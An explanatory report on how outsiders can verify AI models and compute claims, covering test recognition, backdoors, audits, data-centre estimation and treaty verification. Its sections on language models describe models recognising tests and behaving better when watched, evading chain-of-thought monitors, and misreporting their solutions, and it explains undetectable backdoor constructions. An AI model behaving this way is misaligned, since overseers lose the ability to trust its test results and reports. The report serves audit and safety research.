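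The measurements didn't explain the gap. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulators then tested updated cars in the laboratory by repeating one part of the official test over and over, and emissions rose as the repetitions continued. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software recognised the official test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

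The West Virginia engineers exposed the software without setting out to catch anyone, because they measured the cars in real use, which the software didn't classify as a test. California's routine kept controlled laboratory conditions but departed from the pattern the software was written to detect.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) later examined about 900 versions of engine software directly and found a possible test-detecting mechanism in more than 400. They knew what to look for because the road measurements had already raised the suspicion.

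### The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard

A developer can get a misleading result by submitting a different version from the one it releases, without any software that recognises tests. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta mentioned in its announcement that the ranked model was an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned for conversation. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd.

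LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model had been customised to please voters. Meta had disclosed the difference, but someone who saw only the ranking would have expected the downloaded model to perform about as well. Outsiders could check whether it did because Meta had published its weights. A provider that recognises an identity audit and sends only the auditor's questions to the advertised model secretly creates the same mismatch between the model tested and the model people get.

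Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates can also inflate a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer would be expected to land about 20 points above its true level. Tuning for voters probably mattered more in Maverick's case, since luck is unlikely to explain a fall of some 30 places.

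### Models that recognise tests

A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's detection software, which engineers wrote on purpose. This may happen because test scenarios are oddly tidy or resemble published examples. Developers usually call it evaluation awareness. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested.

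OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The newer model scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within the limits its developer intends. In some tests, though, it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

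A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task, and notes that this does no harm on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reserves "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI clarified that it was measuring only the metagaming that the model wrote down. It also cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

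A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so Anthropic also examines its models' internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer cheema, relays the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

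That percentage doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2 behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of either, which is a fair objection because the meaning of a good score depends on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 20% of the tasks it takes to be real and in 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, the misbehaviour rate that testers observe is

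observed rate = 2% × *r* + 20% × (1 − *r*)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises as tests and 20% of those it doesn't. If it recognises half of them, it will misbehave in 11% overall. If a later version recognised 90%, the observed rate would fall to 3.8%, even though its behaviour in real use hadn't changed. For a similar reason, Mowshowitz reads the unchanged alignment scores of GPT-6.2 Astra as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. This follows only if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, which the scores can't establish.

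One way to measure the effect is to give a model the same task with and without a clue that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by an outside researcher who posts as peralice, reports this comparison for two Claude models. The task was a honeypot, a scenario built to tempt a model into cheating, and the clue was a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts without the sentence and in 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

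The gap for Fable 5.2 is large, but it comes from one scenario, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The added sentence may also have acted as a hint to behave well, as well as revealing that this was a test. Adding a sentence that asks for honest work without mentioning a benchmark could separate the two effects. The comparison is also uninformative if a model recognises the scenario as a test without the clue, because both rates will then be low and the gap will be close to zero, however the model behaves in real use.

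Fable 5.2 was also hard to grade. On a wider set of scenarios, it cheated so rarely that peralice at first thought the graders had flagged the few attempts by mistake. A closer look showed that the model had misreported which numbers its solutions used. A tester who trusted the model's account of its work would have counted those attempts as honest.

### Backdoors designed to be undetectable

Test recognition leaves traces that testers can look for, but mathematicians have proved that some backdoors could escape any practical examination. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model respond differently to inputs carrying a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as loan approvals and refusals.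 The classifier works normally, but the company holds a secret key that lets it slightly alter any loan application to get the answer it wants.

"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Imagine an examiner who receives either a clean model or one with a backdoor and has to say which it is. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every examiner with a realistic amount of computing time,

| P(says "backdoor" when there is one) − P(says "backdoor" when there is none) | ≈ 0

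The difference shrinks extremely fast as the secret key gets longer, so in practice the results the examiner is likely to get are not evidence either way.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of the result, which differ in what the examiner can see:

| | Against black-box examiners | Against white-box examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain simple networks built on random features |
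| Assumption | Nobody can forge a digital signature without the key | Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a realistic time |
| What the examiner can't do | Find even one input on which the clean and altered models differ | Tell the two models apart, even with the full network and its training data |

A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In the black-box version, the altered model behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, an examiner would have to forge a signature, and software updates and secure websites also rely on signatures being hard to forge. If *n* random tests find no failures, the failure rate on ordinary inputs is probably at most about 3/*n*, but random tests would practically never include an input that triggers the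 backdoor.

An examiner who can read the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. The white-box version avoids this by hiding the backdoor in numbers that are supposed to be random. The company draws them from a slightly different distribution and then trains the model normally. Detecting the difference would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

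These theorems describe what a skilled and dishonest developer could build. They are not evidence that any particular commercial model contains such a backdoor, or that ordinary training creates one by accident. The white-box proof doesn't cover transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that in some settings a user can neutralise an undetectable backdoor by adding random noise to the inputs, without learning whether the model had one.

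#### Looking for tampering in open-weight models

Backdoors planted by ordinary training are easier to find, because they tend to leave traces. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a scanner for open-weight language models. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner extracts memorised text and searches it for phrases that change the model's internal activity and answers in characteristic ways. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It also needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a closed service.

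A scan that finds a working trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor, since anyone with the same files can test the trigger. A clean scan is much weaker evidence that there is no backdoor, because it only makes the kinds the scanner was built to find less likely, and a cryptographic backdoor might leave nothing to detect. Comparing the file's hash with the publisher's is an easier way to check whether a third party altered the file after release, but it can't reveal a backdoor that the publisher planted.

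### The argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Since testers can't try every input, they have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures and hidden triggers. With access to the model's internals, they can search for weaknesses more systematically by calculating which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer.

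A model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. Comparing answers might turn up examples of this, but finding none would prove little. Showing that the model's internal states didn't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones would be stronger evidence that the model couldn't treat them differently. This is hard to show, because a tool may miss a distinction that exists. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such tools are imperfect.

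Auditors who can retrain a copy of a model can also find out what it is able to do when it isn't refusing, which matters if somebody might steal the weights. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests without removing the underlying knowledge, and further training on a few examples can make that knowledge accessible again. Retraining may also help against a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, though the auditor would still need to check that the retraining had worked.

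Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI let SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, test several variants of it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant with its external biological filters switched off. That variant rarely refused a set of requests about evading biosecurity screening, which earlier OpenAI models had refused when tested in the same way. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused them all. A tester with an ordinary account would therefore have seen nothing wrong, and wouldn't have learned that the refusals depended almost entirely on the filters.

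After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the set. The result is encouraging, but as with Grok, only requests the developer hadn't seen could show whether the fix went beyond the reported failure.

#### Proposals for wider access

Developers object to deeper access mainly because it could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses through a special interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

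Tlaie and Farrell (2025) make a similar proposal in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, but concentrate on remote work. They consider on-site visits better but not yet feasible. They match each technique to the access it requires and recommend several layers of protection against theft, including secure hardware and legal agreements. They would start with the most advanced models or the riskiest uses, and have national bodies certify the evaluators. OpenAI has since hosted three researchers at its offices to investigate the Hugging Face breach, so visits are possible at least on a small scale.

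Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope, and describe it as little more than asking a machine whether it is safe. That understates the value of behavioural tests, which record what a system does and don't rely on what it says about itself. They also suggest that an outside evaluator could find hidden backdoors from patterns in a model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its outputs are to small changes. This may well work for clumsy tampering, but the white-box theorem shows that it can't be guaranteed to work in general.

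The most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), would have auditors examine the whole company, including its training processes, records of decisions and staff, because a model can cause harm inside the company even if it is never released. It sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, which nobody yet knows how to do. The proposal recommends the lowest level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

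Under the same proposal, each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. That would deal with part of the Llama 4 problem, since one version's score wouldn't carry over to another.

### What unannounced tests add

All these arrangements depend on the developer's permission unless a law requires access. A developer that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, limit the auditors' questions or choose which version they see. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. It proposes standard terms of engagement and disclosure of financial ties, which would reduce that influence but wouldn't remove it.

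Even a developer that cooperates can decide a lot about an outside test, as SecureBio's work with OpenAI shows. OpenAI granted access on 26 October 2026, supplied updated variants on 6 November and released the model on 17 November. SecureBio tested the variants OpenAI provided and delivered its final report 18 days after getting access. There is no evidence that OpenAI misled SecureBio. But a company could hand over a well-behaved variant and release a different one, and auditors who saw only the first could not tell.

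Anyone with an ordinary account can test the released service without telling the developer. This tester sees less than an invited auditor, but the developer can't prepare a special version or fix particular answers in advance. The developer can still close the account if it notices the testing, whereas Volkswagen couldn't take back a car that someone had already bought. If the requests look like normal traffic, the developer and the model are both less likely to detect the test, although a capable model may still detect that a situation is artificial.

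The two kinds of test are most useful when someone compares their results. The West Virginia engineers had road measurements and laboratory results for the same cars, and the disagreement between them needed explaining. An AI auditor could send requests to the version supplied by the developer while another tester sends similar requests to the public service from an ordinary account. If the answers differ by more than the usual random variation, either the two systems differ or something about one of the tests has changed the behaviour.

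Outsiders can't fully reproduce the road test for an AI model, however. The engineers could drive on public roads, but ordinary use of an AI model takes place in private conversations that only the provider can see. The closest equivalent for GPT-6 Astra was a simulation that OpenAI ran, based on more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks. By OpenAI's count, the model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

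## Can outsiders check claims about computing power?

Outsiders with an account can test a finished model, but they can't watch a company train it. They can only check whether the figures the company publishes about the training are possible and consistent with one another.

### Do the published figures fit together?

Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI models and hardware. Its paper *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to estimate how many operations a training run took. An outsider can start from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the chips and how long they ran. If a developer publishes enough information for both methods, the two estimates should roughly match.

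The usual formula for the first method is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Passing a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The calculation includes only the parameters that are active for a given token, which matters for a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3.

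DeepSeek (2024) reported that V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get an answer 18 times too high.

DeepSeek also reported that this main stage of training took 2.664 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800. Each chip must then have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* takes the H800's top speed as 1,500 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so the chips ran at about 23% of top speed. Large training runs fall well short of top speed because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% of top speed as the typical range.

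V3's utilisation percentage depends on which of the chip's top speeds it is measured against. DeepSeek did only some of the work with 8-bit numbers, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* notes that this gives less than a twofold gain over the usual 16 bits. Utilisation would be about 35% if measured against the chip's 16-bit top speed.

Epoch AI attributes the low figure to traffic between chips. V3 sends each token to eight experts, most of them on other chips. If all that traffic had used the cluster's slower connections, the first delivery of tokens to the experts alone would have taken more than 11 days of a 55-day run. DeepSeek reduced the delay by keeping chips busy while data moved.

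This comparison could have exposed a false claim. At top speed, the chips could have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in the reported hours, a little over four times the estimate. If V3's size and training data had required more than that, at least one of the published numbers would have been wrong.

But figures that fit together can still be false. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and twice as many hours as it reported, the utilisation would still come out at 23%, because the ratio of tokens to hours would be the same.

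Outsiders can check the parameter count of DeepSeek's V3 because it is an open-weight model. Epoch AI calculated from the published configuration file that the experts account for about 653 billion of the 671 billion parameters. The file doesn't record how many tokens DeepSeek used for training. Epoch AI accepted 14.8 trillion tokens as reasonable for a model of this scale.

Some people doubted DeepSeek's reported total because V3 outperformed models such as Meta's Llama 3 70B, which used about twice as much compute. Epoch AI attributes the difference mainly to V3's better design and found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported. That seems fair, but it depends largely on DeepSeek's own account being coherent. Developers of closed models often publish neither the number of parameters nor the number of training tokens, so outsiders cannot use the formula.

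### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek added 119,000 chip-hours for training V3 to handle longer texts and 5,000 for later training, which brought the total to 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.576 million. In January 2025, journalists rounded this to $6 million in headlines about the cost of the model.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called that figure wrong in *DeepSeek Debates*. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. They also believed that it had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800, and that it shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it.

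The two sides were mostly measuring different things. DeepSeek's report says its total covers only the official training of V3, on a cluster of 2,048 chips, and leaves out earlier research and experiments. That cluster is about 4% of the 50,000 chips, so a company could own 50,000 and still have used only 2.8 million chip-hours on the final run. Patel and colleagues were right that the headline misled people about what it takes to develop such a model, but their estimates don't contradict DeepSeek's figure. The count of 50,000 is also their own belief, and they refer readers to a separate SemiAnalysis model for the details.

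Even the cost of a final run is uncertain when the developer doesn't report the hours used. To compare final runs with research spending, Epoch AI divides the number of operations by the speed the chips probably achieved, then multiplies the resulting hours by a rental price. It assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35%, so at any given rental price the highest estimate is more than twice the lowest.

DeepSeek at first gave no cost for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. Epoch AI estimated about $1 million on top of V3's training, but warned that its calculation could be too high by a factor of two because DeepSeek had not published one setting. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* later reported DeepSeek's own figure of $294,000 and that R1 had trained for 80 hours on 512 H800 chips. That is about 41,000 chip-hours, or $82,000 at $2 an hour, so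 the $294,000 must include other work or a higher hourly price.

DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned Nvidia A100 chips, which it had used for early experiments. Outsiders could not have discovered these chips through calculations about the final training run.

### Estimating a data centre's capacity from above

A building full of AI chips gives off so much heat that most of its cooling equipment has to be outside, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group finds data centres through news, company statements and satellite images, then looks for the cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

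Analysts count the cooling units and measure features such as the number and width of the fans. A statistical model, based on specifications for hundreds of cooling products, converts those features into the heat each unit can remove. The analysts then calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power, gives an estimate of the number of chips.

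At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated the capacity of seven cooling towers at 210.5 megawatts. The flow of cooling water listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts. Permits for diesel generators, which companies usually need because of the pollution, can also provide clues, since the applications list the number of generators and their power output. But plans change, and the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup power than their peak demand.

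Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Those comparisons probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned it using some of the same data. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause much larger errors. The model once gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for the building's size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

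Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists these as the three largest in operation in November. The last column applies the factor of 1.4:

| Data centre | Estimated IT power | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 741–1,452 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 676–1,324 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 589–1,154 MW |

The ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be different. But some sites have better evidence than the general range implies. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

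Such estimates are good enough to test some company statements. SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus 2 in Memphis, said in a securities filing that its next expansion would add at least 220,000 processors and over 400 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* puts the whole site at about 830 megawatts or more if that expansion is complete. By June 2026, the visible cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts and the power supply about 900. This is consistent with the filing, and SpaceXAI is very unlikely to have installed that much equipment just to make the filing look true.

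#### Huawei's campus at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied the same method to a site in Inner Mongolia. The campus has many nearly identical buildings, but only some have dense cooling equipment on the roof. Cottier and Bye identified four buildings likely to hold AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts.

The images also indicated which buildings were running. One showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were turning. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were running.

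Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a data center, so Epoch AI inferred the types from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. It estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C processors and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equal in performance to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is nearly four times the bottom. The central estimate was 89,000 until 6 November, according to Epoch AI's log of revisions, *AI data centers updates*.

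Epoch AI estimates that its data centre database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The database can miss smaller sites and buildings with no obvious fans outside, such as some of Amazon's standard buildings, which hold tens of thousands of chips. Outsiders can use this evidence to confirm that a large data centre exists, but not to show that a company or country has no others.

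Readers can only partly check this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model privately. Epoch AI publishes its method but, according to the federation, doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

### Why capacity doesn't show use

Vapour above a cooling tower shows that computers are running, but not whether they are training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. Epoch AI's ranking gives the power a site can draw, not how much it uses. A site may also run many jobs at once, and several companies may share it. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceXAI's chips there serve Anthropic and Cursor as well as SpaceXAI. The terms on which AI companies rent computing power are often secret.

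The largest sites are now so powerful that a training run like DeepSeek-V3's would hardly stand out. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100 chips. At 30% of their top 8-bit speed, that many chips could perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations of such a run in about 83 minutes. The chips at Horinger could do it in about 19 hours. A real run wouldn't spread so neatly over a whole site, but even months of satellite images couldn't rule out a training run of that size there.

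Computing capacity sets an upper limit on training, which an outsider could use to refute an exaggerated claim. If a company said it had trained a model with more operations than its known chips could have performed in the time, either the claim would be false or the company would have had access to other chips.

### Following chips to their buyers

Outsiders can also estimate capacity by counting chips as companies sell and ship them. Epoch AI's database of AI chip imports, described on its page *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs and domestic production data to estimate where the chips are. Customs data won't show where smuggled chips went, so some of the best public evidence about smuggling comes from criminal cases.

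In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company, with exporting advanced AI chips to China without a licence. The shipping documents named freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia as the recipients. Investigators compared these documents with payment records and found that the money, including one payment of $1 million, had come from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China.

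In a Texas case that US prosecutors made public in December 2025, a businessman had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Court documents said that he and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. Prosecutors also alleged that members of the smuggling network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Relabelled processors, like missile parts with their serial numbers ground off, are harder for investigators to trace.

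Both investigations relied on records held in the United States, where officials can demand shipping papers and bank statements. After the chips leave the country, a payment may identify a buyer, but that buyer may be another intermediary. TSMC's records similarly led to Sophgo's order but didn't show how the dies reached Huawei. Neither shipping papers nor bank statements show which data centre received the chips or which model they trained.

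ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without something like the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. Such rules would help most where the government can regulate the seller or cloud provider.

### Checks that don't need the other side's consent

If governments agreed to limit AI training, they would need stronger evidence than outsiders can now collect. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to establish that the declared uses of AI chips are as described and that there are no undeclared uses. The paper considers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and a government determined to hide a violation.

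One proposal for verifying AI agreements describes six largely independent layers: security features inside chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It suggests that intelligence may be the only layer feasible without the other side's participation, but its effectiveness is unclear and other countries would find its conclusions hard to check. The proposal treats satellite images and public information as useful supplements that could not verify an agreement alone.

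*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so each site could be small and hard to notice. But every site would need AI chips, which come from a narrow supply chain that governments could monitor. This plan requires help from chip manufacturers, and it would work much less well against a country that made its own chips, unless that country also let inspectors monitor its factories.

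A whistleblower can contact a foreign government without their employer's permission, but a formal programme that protects whistleblowers from retaliation needs the consent of the government that could punish them. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes relatively simple to set up. How well they work would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

### Inspections, attestation and recomputation

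The simplest check that needs consent is to let inspectors in. They could count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. Scher and Thiergart say these inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them.

Counting chips would locate them without showing how they are used, so the proposals add compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of its work, and the verifier checks whether the entries account for all the chip time. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verified work accounts for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 are far too few for a run like V3's, which took 2.664 million. But fourteen such data centres would have a total of 2.8 million unexplained hours, so a verifier who examined each separately could miss a run spread across all fourteen.

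To check the register, a verifier could repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust and see whether the results match. This could test a training claim such as DeepSeek's figure of 14.8 trillion tokens, which is an unverified input to the formula. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted facility "a tall order" because it would handle both sides' most valuable secrets.

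Another proposal is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for instance, might have fast internal links but only a slow link to everything outside. The slow link could carry a model's answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data that groups need to train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access, though they wouldn't have to see any code.

#### Chips that report on themselves

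In hardware attestation, a chip makes a statement about itself or the software it is running and signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip. Others can then check that the statement came from that chip. If the statement includes a hash of the model's code and weights, a verifier can compare the model in use with the one somebody tested. Cai and colleagues had this kind of hardware in mind as a remedy for model substitution.

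A chip could also show its location by replying to messages from servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within one thousandth of a second means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. The chip wouldn't have to reveal its exact position.

All this depends on the key staying secret, because someone who extracted it could sign false statements elsewhere. Some of Nvidia's processors already offer a protected mode with attestation, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. A country that exports chips could require such features before sale, so that buyers would consent by buying the chips.

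Rivals might also suspect that the chip's maker had built in a backdoor. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advises against relying on any chip that both sides must trust. It notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Altered cells are also hard to find under an electron microscope, which supports this caution.

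#### A design for governments that don't trust each other

Cankaya's system works with existing AI chips and keeps the operator's data inside the data centre. It would work as follows:

1. Simple devices on the network cables compute hashes of all the data that enters or leaves a group of servers. They send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The operator keeps the original data and a list of what the servers were supposedly doing at each moment.
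3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator puts that data into a sealed room in the data centre, where each side has its own computers. Both sets of computers confirm that the data matches the hashes, then repeat the calculation and check it against the agreed rules.
5. If the two sides' computers agree, they release a short result, such as confirmation that the sample complied.

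The hashes stop the operator from falsifying the history later, as they would protect the attack records in Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes. Guards, cameras and occasional inspections would have to ensure that no data bypassed the devices.

Cankaya argues that a verifier learns too little by checking only total training compute. A government might want to know whether anyone had tested a model before using it, or was using it for forbidden purposes, and it can't learn either from the number of operations. His system would therefore record every job, which makes it more useful than a simple limit on compute but also more intrusive.

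Sampling can work because a government that cheats in secret has to avoid detection every time. As in tests of safeguards, 300 random checks would probably expose a government that falsified 1% of its declared jobs. This assumes that a check always detects a false job and that the cheating involves data that passes through the monitored cables.

#### How close these methods are to use

The proposals are fairly modest about what is ready:

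| Method | Must the checked party agree? | Proposals' view of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | No | Has precedents, but effectiveness is unclear |
| Satellite images and public information | No | Supplements only |
| Tracking chips through manufacturers and sellers | No, if others make its chips | Work must start early |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usually | Need little preparation, but effectiveness is unclear |
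| Inspectors counting chips | Yes | Possible immediately, given access |
| Attestation by AI chips | Yes, perhaps by buying them | Has unsolved security problems and may require new chips |
| Tamper-resistant processors added to existing chips | Yes | One version could be ready for installation in under two years |
| Network monitoring and recomputation | Yes | Needs substantial research and testing |

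Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they cover need years of research before they can be used. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress on the technical layers, a determined government could get around them. Cankaya's design goal is a system that governments could install within weeks or months, but he does not present this as a forecast. He published his draft partly so that specialists could point out its flaws.

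### When a check fails for no clear reason

A failed check in Cankaya's system wouldn't always mean that somebody had cheated. An operator that can't produce the data behind a hash has plainly failed. But if the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job, or the equipment may have malfunctioned, for example because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory.

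Ordinary rounding differences could also cause false alarms, as they do in tests of model identity. Cankaya cites research in which fixing the order of calculations gave identical results on several Nvidia chips. Doing so would rule out rounding as an innocent explanation for mismatched results, at least on those chips.

He envisions screening millions of jobs every day, so even very rare faults would matter. If one compliant job in a million failed its check, false alarms would occur daily and probably far outnumber real violations.

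If a verifier dismissed alarms as malfunctions, a cheating government could use the same excuse. Treating each alarm as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya recommends testing the system in advance to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations to determine whether the cause was error or malice. He leaves open what those investigations would involve, since that is partly a political question.

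The operator would have its own reason to worry about faults. A verifier could rig its device to fail, leaking one bit of secret information each time a failure kept a result from leaving the sealed room. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on how many faults they will tolerate.

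## What do the law and the rules of evidence allow?

Governments can write a right of inspection into an agreement, but outsiders who examine an AI system uninvited have to rely on general law, which gives them more freedom to open a chip than to probe a hosted model. They then have to persuade people who saw none of the work, including developers who have strong reason to dispute the findings.

### Opening a chip, or asking who bought it

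When a laboratory photographs a chip, it copies the layout of the circuits. US law calls that layout a mask work and gives its owner the exclusive right to copy it, but the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 makes an exception for study. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on exclusive rights* (2023) allows a person to reproduce a mask work solely to teach, analyse or evaluate its techniques, circuitry, logic flow or arrangement of components.

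Congress wrote the exception with competitors in mind. A legislative explanation reproduced by IP Mall, an archive of intellectual-property documents, says that competitors may study a protected chip and use what they learn in their own chips, as long as the new layout is original and not a substantial copy. A laboratory that only wants to identify which factory made a die does much less than that. But the exception covers only rights in the layout, so it wouldn't release a laboratory from a confidentiality agreement.

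The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943*, on trade secrets, treats reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product as a lawful way to get information, unless a contract says otherwise. Article 3 covers observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is publicly available, or one that the examiner lawfully holds with no valid duty to refrain. Someone who buys an Ascend processor on the open market is therefore in a stronger legal position than a customer who received an early sample under a confidentiality agreement, while a customer who only rents time on the processor has no hardware to take apart.

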